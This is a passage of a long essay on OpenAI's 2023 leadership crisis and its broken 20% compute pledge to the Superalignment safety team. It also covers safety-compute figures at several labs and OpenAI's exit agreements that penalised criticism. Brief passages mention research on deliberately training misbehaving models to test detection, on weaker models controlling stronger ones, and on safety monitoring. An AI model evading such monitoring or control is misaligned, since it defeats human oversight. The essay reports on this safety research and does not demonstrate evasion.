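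Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to trial coverage in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). McCauley spoke of resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Both directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch, a year before Altman's removal, from screenshots on social media. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

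Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave another explanation in an email to colleagues two days after the firing. *Why Sam Altman was fired*, an article on the site Indian Television, prints the email in full. Scott described a "perfectly natural tension" between OpenAI's research and product divisions. He wrote that the success of ChatGPT had drawn chips and staff towards products, and that researchers blamed the product side when they had to wait for machines. He added that Sutskever resented the rise of Jakub Pachocki, a former subordinate whom Altman had put in charge of the main research directions.

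The memo partly supports the second point, since one of its complaints is that Altman had told Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting things about how he would run the company. The compute explanation is weaker. Scott had not been in the board's discussions, and his employer badly wanted Altman's side to win. A quarrel over chips also does not explain why three directors from outside the company voted the same way as Sutskever, though it may have damaged his relationship with Altman.

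WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, attributed Altman's firing to a loss of trust between him and the old board. It ruled out concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024). I doubt that trust and safety were so separate, because one of the statements that Murati called false was about a safety review. But the finding is still evidence against the popular story that a cautious board fired Altman to slow down AI.

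### From Friday to Tuesday

The directors voted to remove Altman on Thursday 16 November and told Murati that night that she would be interim chief executive. On Friday she warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the board spoke to Altman at noon, Pacific time. The announcement went online immediately. Brockman resigned within hours, and by the end of the night Pachocki and a handful of other researchers had resigned too.

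Altman's side started work on an alternative the next morning. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, a summary of an April 2026 interview, says Brockman described how a backup company called "Phoenix" took shape at Altman's house that Saturday. At 7:42 a.m. Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea", and by 8:25 p.m. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had the papers ready for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday.

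That weekend the directors also held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea but recalled in his deposition that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Microsoft could probably have blocked the deal if its approval rights over mergers still applied.

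Meanwhile, Murati and other OpenAI executives told the directors at one meeting that the executive team would quit unless the board explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary in the newsletter The Batch. Sutskever remembered the executives warning that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would go against its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission.

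Toner's reply was defensible as a statement of the board's duties, because the directors were bound to serve the mission, not the company's investors. But it was a poor answer to the threat, because if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would keep building much the same models with the same chips, and the nonprofit would have no say over them.

On Sunday Altman came back to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate. Murati had moved to rehire him (Fortune, 2023). The directors refused and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues would join Microsoft.

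The staff letter appeared on Monday morning. The journalist Kara Swisher reported that 505 of 700 employees had signed it. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported more than 700 signatures by the afternoon, from a staff of about 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported 747 by the end of the day, or 97% of the company.

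Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, also signed three days after it. He had expected staff not to "feel strongly either way" about the firing. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, he told the court that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Brockman considers Sutskever's public change of heart a turning point.

### What the letter demanded

The signatories told the board that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wanted all the current directors to resign after appointing two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and reinstating Altman and Brockman. Taylor was a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd was a former congressman.

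The threat was less definite than most retellings suggest. The signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft's new subsidiary, but two sentences later they promised to "take this step imminently" unless the board gave in. An employee who signed and then stayed could fairly claim not to have broken a promise, which made it easier to sign. Still, the directors could not safely assume that all 747 signatories were bluffing, since a few dozen departures from key teams could have crippled the company.

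On Monday night the board was still refusing to resign and was prepared to test whether staff would really leave, according to a person with direct knowledge of the talks cited by The Irish Times. It gave way the next day, so nobody found out how many of the 747 employees who had threatened to leave would have done so.

The staff got most of what they had asked for. OpenAI announced on Tuesday night that Altman would return, with Taylor as chair of a new board, 404 Media reported in *OpenAI Announces Sam Altman Is Returning as CEO With a 'New Board'*. Brockman came back too. But D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, kept his seat. The third director was Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary whom the letter had not suggested. Altman regained his board seat almost four months later.

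### Why the threat was credible

The signatories had less to lose by quitting because, they wrote, Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone at OpenAI. Nadella later confirmed in a deposition that hiring the whole team would have cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match the staff's pay and unvested equity (shares they had not yet earned). That was almost twice what Microsoft had pledged to invest in OpenAI and an average of more than $32 million per employee, although individual amounts would have varied enormously.

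Microsoft could also give them something to work on. It already ran the data centres that OpenAI used and had certain rights to OpenAI's existing models, according to Search Engine Journal (2023). This was an important advantage over Phoenix, which would have needed a lot of money and compute before it could train anything. As Sutskever told the court in 2026, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer" (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

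The threat convinced some well-informed outsiders. On the Monday, the chip analysts Patel and Nishball (2023) wrote in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team* as if the transfer had already happened, and called what remained the "OpenAI Rump State". The transfer never happened, but a director reading such analysis had little reason to expect Microsoft's plan to fail.

Other employers were trying to hire OpenAI's staff. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who sent him a CV, and an investor in OpenAI said that rivals were "crawling all over" the company's staff. Customers had begun to ask two other model developers, Anthropic and Cohere, about alternatives. OpenAI had few assets that would keep their value if the researchers left, because it rented its computers and Microsoft could use its models.

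Leaving would still have been hard for some of them. Reiichiro Nakano, a member of the technical staff, wrote on X that he had signed while on a work visa and applying for permanent residence. Boris Power, the head of applied research, also said he risked losing his visa. Nakano trusted that someone would take care of people in his position. Microsoft's guarantee made that hope more reasonable than a start-up planned over a weekend would have.

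### Money, pressure and conviction

The crisis also threatened a tender offer, an arranged sale in which employees could sell their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Search Engine Journal listed the sale as in jeopardy that weekend. If OpenAI collapsed, many employees would lose a chance to turn their shares into cash, and employees' shares would lose much of their value.

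So an employee who cared only about money had good reason to sign, as did one who cared only about the mission and thought the directors were wrecking the company. The number of signatures doesn't show which motive employees had, and most of the 747 who signed probably had some of both.

Murati's and Sutskever's signatures are more informative, because their views of Altman are on record. Murati testified that Altman had been deceptive and was "creating chaos", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. But she also criticised the board's decision to fire him, saying it had left OpenAI "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what it was worth. Both had accused Altman of dishonesty, yet both signed the letter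 to bring him back. Employees could evidently sign despite a low opinion of Altman, so the letter is weak evidence that 97% of the staff trusted him.

The directors also made it easy to side against them by firing a popular chief executive without giving the staff a concrete reason. Nadella, whose company had the most money at stake, could not get a clear explanation either and called the affair "amateur city". Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not checked Murati's claims with the people they concerned, and said in the deposition that it "didn't occur" to him. Employees might have hesitated to sign if they had read his memo or heard Murati's later testimony, but almost none of them had this information in November 2023.

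Colleagues also put pressure on one another. The Irish Times, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that staff pushed Sutskever to change sides over the weekend. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If the reports were accurate, the two men were helping to organise the revolt that restored them. A missing name also becomes conspicuous once most of a company has signed, and by the end only 23 people had not signed.

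One of the 23 was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he agreed that the board should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board to replace it. The signatories did ask for two "lead independent directors", which is not quite the same. He also said there had been pressure to sign. He had less to lose than most of his colleagues, since he had not been at OpenAI long enough for any of his equity to vest.

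OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. By his account, he had written a memo warning that the company's defences against foreign spies were inadequate, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. OpenAI's human resources department then gave him a formal warning. Before the dismissal, he said, the company questioned him about his team's loyalty and his own activity during the November crisis, and told him that without the memo he would have received only another warning. His equity, worth nearly $1 million, was about to start vesting. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused.

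OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. He had sent a planning document to outside researchers, and the company said that the document contained confidential information and that he had not been forthcoming when asked about it. He replied that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such drafts was normal at OpenAI. A company spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to the dismissal and that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims.

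His case shows that at least one person felt pushed to sign and later lost his job, but not that he lost it for refusing. By his own account, the memo is a more likely cause. He is the only source for the questions about loyalty, but if he reported them accurately, they suggest that OpenAI still cared months later which side people had taken.

### Who brought Altman back

Hetzner judged at the time that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis, and the order of events supports this. On Sunday, Microsoft, several investors and OpenAI's executives wanted Altman back, but the directors turned him down. They gave in on Tuesday, after 97% of the staff had signed a letter threatening to leave. Without the letter, Microsoft might have hired Altman, Brockman and a few dozen researchers, and Shear would still have had most of OpenAI's staff.

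But other pressures grew over the same two days. OpenAI's venture investors were exploring legal action, which they thought they might file as soon as Tuesday. Sutskever's defection left only three directors defending the decision. The staff could threaten to join Microsoft's subsidiary only because Microsoft had created one. Nadella testified that he had wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from joining Google or Musk's company, or from founding another. He feared that employees would "leave en masse", which would have hurt Microsoft as well as OpenAI (The American Bazaar, 2026). He made his offer to protect Microsoft's investment, but it also made the employees' threat believable.

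The choice of new directors shows most clearly who had influence once the board began to yield. On Tuesday, Altman discussed candidates by text with Nadella, Scott and Smith. Nadella rejected one name with "No", and Scott answered another with "Strong strong no". GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported that Nadella testified he had objected to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. When Altman proposed Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, he asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept them. Smith thought Summers "too risky" but lost the argument, so Microsoft did not get everything it wanted. Ordinary employees took no part in the conversation, although 747 of them had made it possible.

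How far Nadella pushed for Altman's return is still in dispute. McCauley testified that Nadella seemed interested in restoring the old leadership, and Nadella denied demanding it, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He had told interviewers on the Monday that he would back Altman at either company. The text messages and emails are genuine but should be read with caution, because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits and wanted to show that Microsoft had too much control. A different selection might have shown the employees playing a larger part.

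I think the staff's threat was probably necessary for Altman's return, but it would not have been enough without an employer that had the money and chips to hire everyone. The episode therefore does little to settle the disagreement between Bahat and those who think that investors decide. The scarce researchers won, as Bahat would expect, but so did the chief executive and the largest investor, who wanted the same thing. This makes the episode weak evidence of what would happen if 97% of a lab's staff wanted something that its chief executive and largest investor opposed.

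### A new board and the same policies

Sutskever, Toner and McCauley never returned to the board, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 to found a rival lab. Altman regained his seat in March 2024, when WilmerHale finished its review. The law firm had examined more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI's summary. Taylor told reporters that the review found the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). OpenAI never published the full report. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that had brought Altman back, so they were hardly neutral about whether that deal had been right.

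Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, told the court that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. That was a loss for anyone who wanted the board to restrain the company. The size of the loss is hard to judge because the old directors had not restrained the company much either. They had failed to get advance notice of ChatGPT, and they lost their strongest power, the power to remove the chief executive, within five days of using it.

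There is no sign that the revolt changed anything about compute. The signatories had made no demands about chips, training runs or release rules. Scott believed that the only sensible answer to the rivalry between research and products was to get more compute for both. Altman had already chosen that approach, and OpenAI continued it at a much larger scale.

Safety work fared worse. At the end of 2024 OpenAI told Campbell that it would dissolve her group, the AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. She could have looked for another job at OpenAI, but she left because she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. Under cross-examination she accepted that commercial AI products need a great deal of compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice. The employees who threatened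 to leave in November 2023 had not asked OpenAI to keep its promise to provide compute to Sutskever and Aschenbrenner's team.

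## OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team

OpenAI made that promise in July 2023, four months before the board fired Altman. It was setting up a research team called Superalignment to find ways to make AI systems do what people intend, even when the systems are much smarter than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, led the team. The company admitted that it had no solution, because its existing methods relied on people supervising a model's work, and people would not be able to supervise a system much smarter than themselves.

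*Introducing Superalignment* set out OpenAI's plan to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then scale up its work with "vast amounts of compute". The team would use AI models to help assess hard tasks and to search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. It would also deliberately train some models to misbehave, to see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

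Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The commentary *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* called the pledge "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower", although its author doubted that the research plan would work.

### What 20% could mean

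The pledge applied to the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, and the company was about to secure much more. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" from its account, so its readers could easily have concluded that safety would get a fifth of all the compute OpenAI acquired until 2027.

It was also unclear how the promised computing power would be divided over the four years. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune investigation into the pledge, quotes a source who said that the team never learned how to calculate its share. It might have been 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

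Suppose, for example, that OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its capacity then tripled every year. Tripling is a reasonable guess because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the world's AI capacity has grown slightly faster than that, and OpenAI's has grown faster still. The table shows each year's safety compute in units, with its share of OpenAI's capacity in brackets.

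| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 |
| 20% of 2023 capacity, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (7%) | 20 (2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 |
| 20% of 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 |

Under the most generous interpretation, the safety team would get forty times as much compute as under the least generous one. The first row does not fit OpenAI's wording, but it is probably how many people outside the company understood the promise. The other two rows both fit, and under either one, safety research would get a shrinking share of the company's compute even if OpenAI did exactly what it promised. The same number of chips would also allow fewer experiments on each new, larger generation of models.

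### What the team received

Half a dozen people who knew the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It received a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for extra chips, known as "flex" compute, but executives routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said it had to give up more ambitious ideas for lack of compute.

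Two years later, a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz gave a more exact figure. Semafor covered the investigation that April in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). In the passage on the team, which thezvi reprints in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". Team members believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes.

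Nearly all these sources are anonymous, and the two groups may overlap. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their equity, but this means outsiders cannot judge what grievances they had. Still, Leike complained about compute under his own name, and the accounts agree on the main point.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. A share of 1% to 2% is far below the 20% for the first year in the second row of the table. It is also below the 5% in the third row, though not by much if capacity had already grown a lot by the spring of 2024. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, nobody could have proved a breach before 2027. The company had also dedicated the compute to the problem, not to this team alone, and expected "many teams to contribute", so it could have counted alignment work done by other teams.

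OpenAI made none of these arguments to Kahn, because it did not respond to his request for comment. Murati's response to Leike's complaint also counts against them. She reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She probably would not have said that if she had thought the company was keeping its word.

### Sutskever and Leike leave

Sutskever did not return to work after helping to remove Altman, and Kahn's sources said he no longer helped direct the team. He had been the only member with enough standing in the company to argue successfully for chips. Five sources told Kahn that the compute shortage got worse after the November crisis, while another said the team had been short from the start. Both accounts may be right, since a team already short of compute would have suffered from losing its strongest advocate.

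In mid-May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving, and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike resigned within days and was much more critical. He wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

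OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post that did not mention the 20%. They thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work, but emphasized rigorous testing of the models it was building.

One argument for that approach is that research on present models gives quick feedback, whereas trying to align systems that do not exist yet could use many expensive chips without producing results. But that would have been a reason to revise the pledge publicly. Instead, OpenAI left the pledge unchanged for ten months while its managers turned down the team's requests.

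More researchers left over the summer. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, the former governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that about 16 people remained of the 30 or so who had worked on the safety of future, more powerful systems. Those who left included John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo had quit in April and was a critic of the company, so his count is not neutral. He could not speak to everyone's reasons for leaving, but he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". Some of those who stayed could continue similar projects on other teams.

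### Why a public promise was not enough

Sutskever and Leike were better placed to get compute than almost any other employee. Sutskever was a co-founder and chief scientist, Leike ran the alignment team, and OpenAI had publicly announced the allocation. They still could not get the chips, probably mainly because executives faced so few consequences for refusing. The pledge had no yearly schedule, no agreed measure and no outside auditor. Each refusal was a small decision in a quarterly budget, and product teams had an immediate use for the same hardware.

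The promise also helped OpenAI keep safety researchers before the company had delivered any of the compute. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it was "a pretty effective retention tool". Researchers who might have left in 2023 stayed because they expected resources that the New Yorker valued at potentially more than $1 billion. Once they learned that the compute was not coming, their only strong response was to leave, which would not prevent OpenAI from selling ChatGPT.

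Their departure hurt OpenAI's reputation, bringing days of bad publicity and giving critics a concrete reason to distrust the company's other commitments. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee that May, and in August it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. The departures may have hastened these steps, but neither step gave the reassigned researchers any computing power. There is no sign that OpenAI restored the allocation.

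An earlier episode at OpenAI went differently. In the company's early years, according to the New Yorker, executives discussed a plan to get governments to compete to fund it. They dropped the idea after several employees talked about quitting, and a former colleague said that the risk of losing staff had always mattered a lot to Altman. Brockman says that the plan was never serious. If it was serious, the employees were in a better position than the Superalignment team because they objected before the company had committed itself. They also asked it only to drop an untested idea, while Leike needed executives to hand over scarce chips every quarter for four years.

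Even so, the share of OpenAI's computing capacity needed to keep the promise would have fallen quickly. In the example above, OpenAI could have delivered all 80 units in the second row during the fourth year, using 3% of that year's capacity. "Never realistic" therefore plausibly describes the pledge in 2023, when chips were very scarce, but it doesn't fit the full four years well unless Murati had the most generous interpretation in mind.

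### Later figures for safety compute

Leike joined Anthropic soon after he left OpenAI. Anthropic estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026, a kind of figure his old team had lacked. Research and development led by AI systems used about twice as much compute as safety work that week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

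The 6% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20%, because it leaves out the compute that serves customers. If Anthropic divides its compute about evenly between research and customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, then safety research gets about 3% of the total. The 6% figure also covers only one week and does not commit Anthropic to any future level. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its figures to shift if labs coordinate to slow down, but it sets no minimum. Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from within the company may be a more useful commitment. If OpenAI had had that arrangement in 2023, the public would not have had to wait for Leike's resignation to learn about the shortfall.

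In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute costs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This money pays for monitoring OpenAI's existing models, so it does not replace the research budget that the company promised in 2023. Its advantage over a fixed allocation is that it grows with the company, as long as OpenAI monitors the same proportion of its work.

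In November 2026, people outside the labs were still calling for a firm minimum. The LessWrong post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for labs to give safety 25% of their compute once models reach 205 on the ECI, a capability index on which GPT-6 Astra scored 169. ptd chose 25% because nuclear plants often spend 20% to 30% of their capital costs on safety. The analogy is loose, but tying the commitment to capability would at least set a deadline that a lab could not postpone while its models kept improving.

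Any such minimum depends on what counts as safety work, and a lab under pressure has a strong incentive to relabel other projects as safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count too much work as capabilities research than too little, so that labs gain less from relabelling. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data for each job, sort the jobs into categories and publish the totals. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think that extra audits could limit the error to about 6%. If they mean percentage points, that error is as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

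A lab also has to take the extra compute from other uses, which OpenAI's announcement did not address. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take this compute from customers or from capabilities research. In one version, unrestrained development carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts this to 51%. Also cutting capabilities research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by fixing safety's share of compute before it knows how productive safety research will be, unless that research also makes its models more capable.

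## Refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement

Researchers who left OpenAI in early 2024 often said little about why. William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team, resigned in February and answered "no comment" when asked why. Sutskever's farewell message in May was friendly, and Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." Observers wondered whether the company had forced them out or was hiding a dangerous project. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed the silence to OpenAI asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and threatening to cancel their equity if they refused.

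### How the agreement worked

OpenAI's employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, and they tended to think of vested equity as theirs, like salary already paid. But OpenAI told departing employees in a separation letter that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, as Piper showed in a second report for Vox on 22 May 2024. A release of claims is normally a promise not to sue. OpenAI's also came with a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade signatories from ever criticising the company or telling anyone that the agreement existed.

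The secrecy made the threat more effective. People who had signed could not explain their silence to a journalist or warn a colleague who was about to leave, so many current employees did not know that their pay came with this condition.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI also gave departing employees only seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

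One former employee refused to sign the first version of the agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept his equity but had no dependable way to sell it, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The incorporation papers of the company that handles staff equity gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell and let it reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero.

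Scarce skills do little to protect a researcher from such terms. A researcher every lab wants to hire can quickly replace a salary, but a new employer has little reason to make up for millions of dollars the researcher lost by criticising the old one.

### Kokotajlo's decision

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who later counted the departures from OpenAI's safety teams, joined the company in 2022 to forecast AI progress. According to a New York Times article that the NZ Herald reprinted in June 2024, he saw a 50% chance that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can, would arrive by 2027, and a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

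In 2023 Kokotajlo told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and resources guarding against AI's risks. By Kokotajlo's account, Altman said he agreed, but little changed. Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI's safety reviews rarely slowed anything down. He said that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from the joint safety board. A Microsoft spokesperson denied this at the time. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

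Kokotajlo then refused to sign the exit papers. He valued his vested equity at roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c started to find ways of compensating him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another user that the family had $15 left for every $85 he was giving up, which would be about $300,000 if his $1.7 million valuation is right. He added that the family was doing fine and nobody should worry about them.

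Kokotajlo wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, but he had no particular revelation in mind and was "a bit scared of media attention". He described the decision at more length in April 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*. He and his wife had talked it over for a while, consulted friends and taken legal advice. The best argument for signing was that he could criticise OpenAI anyway, since the company would hardly dare to sue him or take the equity. His forecasts gave him a reason to refuse. If superintelligent AI was likely to transform the world by the end of the decade, he doubted that the extra money would matter much to him afterwards.

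Few of his colleagues did the same. Some of his friends signed on their last day without reading all the papers, which mentioned the equity at the top and the ban on criticism a couple of pages later. Others may have assumed such terms were standard, which he half suspected himself. He was also frightened, especially of accidentally breaking the law.

Aschenbrenner had refused a similar agreement shortly before, but the equity he turned down had not yet vested. Kokotajlo thinks this gave OpenAI a stronger legal position and less reason to back down, and believes Aschenbrenner never got the money. Cullen O'Keefe, who left OpenAI for the Institute for Law & AI, said he was under no non-disparagement obligation either, but it is unclear whether he had refused one. The unnamed man whom OpenAI threatened to exclude from tender offers could be another case, or he could be Kokotajlo, since Patel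 says Piper published Kokotajlo's exchange with an OpenAI representative.

Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. This does not make the refusal a bluff, because when he decided he expected to lose it.

### How OpenAI came to change its terms

For about a month, Kokotajlo's refusal had no visible effect on OpenAI's policy. He mentioned the lost equity on LessWrong, where some readers assumed he meant unvested equity, since taking back vested equity would be so unusual. Then Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and many people wanted to know why former staff were so quiet. Piper published her first article that Friday, 17 May. She had seen the agreement, and cited Kokotajlo by name as an example of what it could cost.

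After publication, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources close to the company understood this to be a new policy. When she asked whether the policy was new, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

On Saturday Altman apologised. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, and that the company had already been fixing its paperwork for about a month. He said former employees who had signed and were worried could contact him. The offer was narrow because, although it protected their equity, they still had to ask him individually to release them from their promise not to criticise the company.

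The documents came out the following Wednesday. Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the condition plainly. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement, and Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. Gizmodo reported that the leak suggested Altman knew about the provision. Executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely, so the signatures are not proof, but they made the apology much harder to accept.

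OpenAI went further and said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It would also release former employees from those they had signed, except where the company had promised not to criticise the employee in return. It then wrote to tell former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

The order of events suggests who caused what. Kokotajlo supplied a name and a sum of money, which made the story easier to believe and retell. Piper's first article led to a public promise about equity. The general release came only after the people who leaked the documents had contradicted the company's explanation. Kokotajlo may also have had some influence earlier, because the month that Kwon and Altman mentioned began at about the time he left. But if his refusal led OpenAI to review its paperwork, it did so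 slowly, since its representatives were still pressing people to sign that spring.

Current employees mattered too. Piper's sources described a "firestorm" inside OpenAI after the first article. The employees' support surprised Kokotajlo, who had expected a small news story and some sympathy from people who worry about AI safety. But every employee who held equity would face the same papers one day, so even an engineer who thought Kokotajlo's forecasts were absurd could be furious about the clause. OpenAI could back down without giving up much. By its own account it had never used the power to cancel equity, and keeping the threat would have lost it the trust of the people it most needed to retain.

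Some restrictions remained, and according to TIME, Kokotajlo was still bound in September 2024 by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined OpenAI. When the documents came out, OpenAI had not promised to let every former employee into its tender offers, though a spokesperson said that former staff had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked and that the company did not expect this to change. It was also unclear how many people the company had released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that hundreds of former employees had lost the right to criticise OpenAI, but few had publicly confirmed that they were free to do so.

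OpenAI's terms were harsher than its competitors', as far as outsiders can tell. Kokotajlo told Patel that non-disparagement agreements are fairly common in technology companies, but that employers normally offer a bonus for signing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that the company had included them in its standard severance agreements but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that Anthropic had been removing them since June, within weeks of Piper's articles, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Much less is public about the terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

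### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and other former employees soon asked for more than the right to speak without losing money. On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to AI companies. Eleven had worked or still worked at OpenAI, and the other two were a former and a current employee of Google DeepMind. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signatories argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account while governments did not, and asked the companies to accept four principles:

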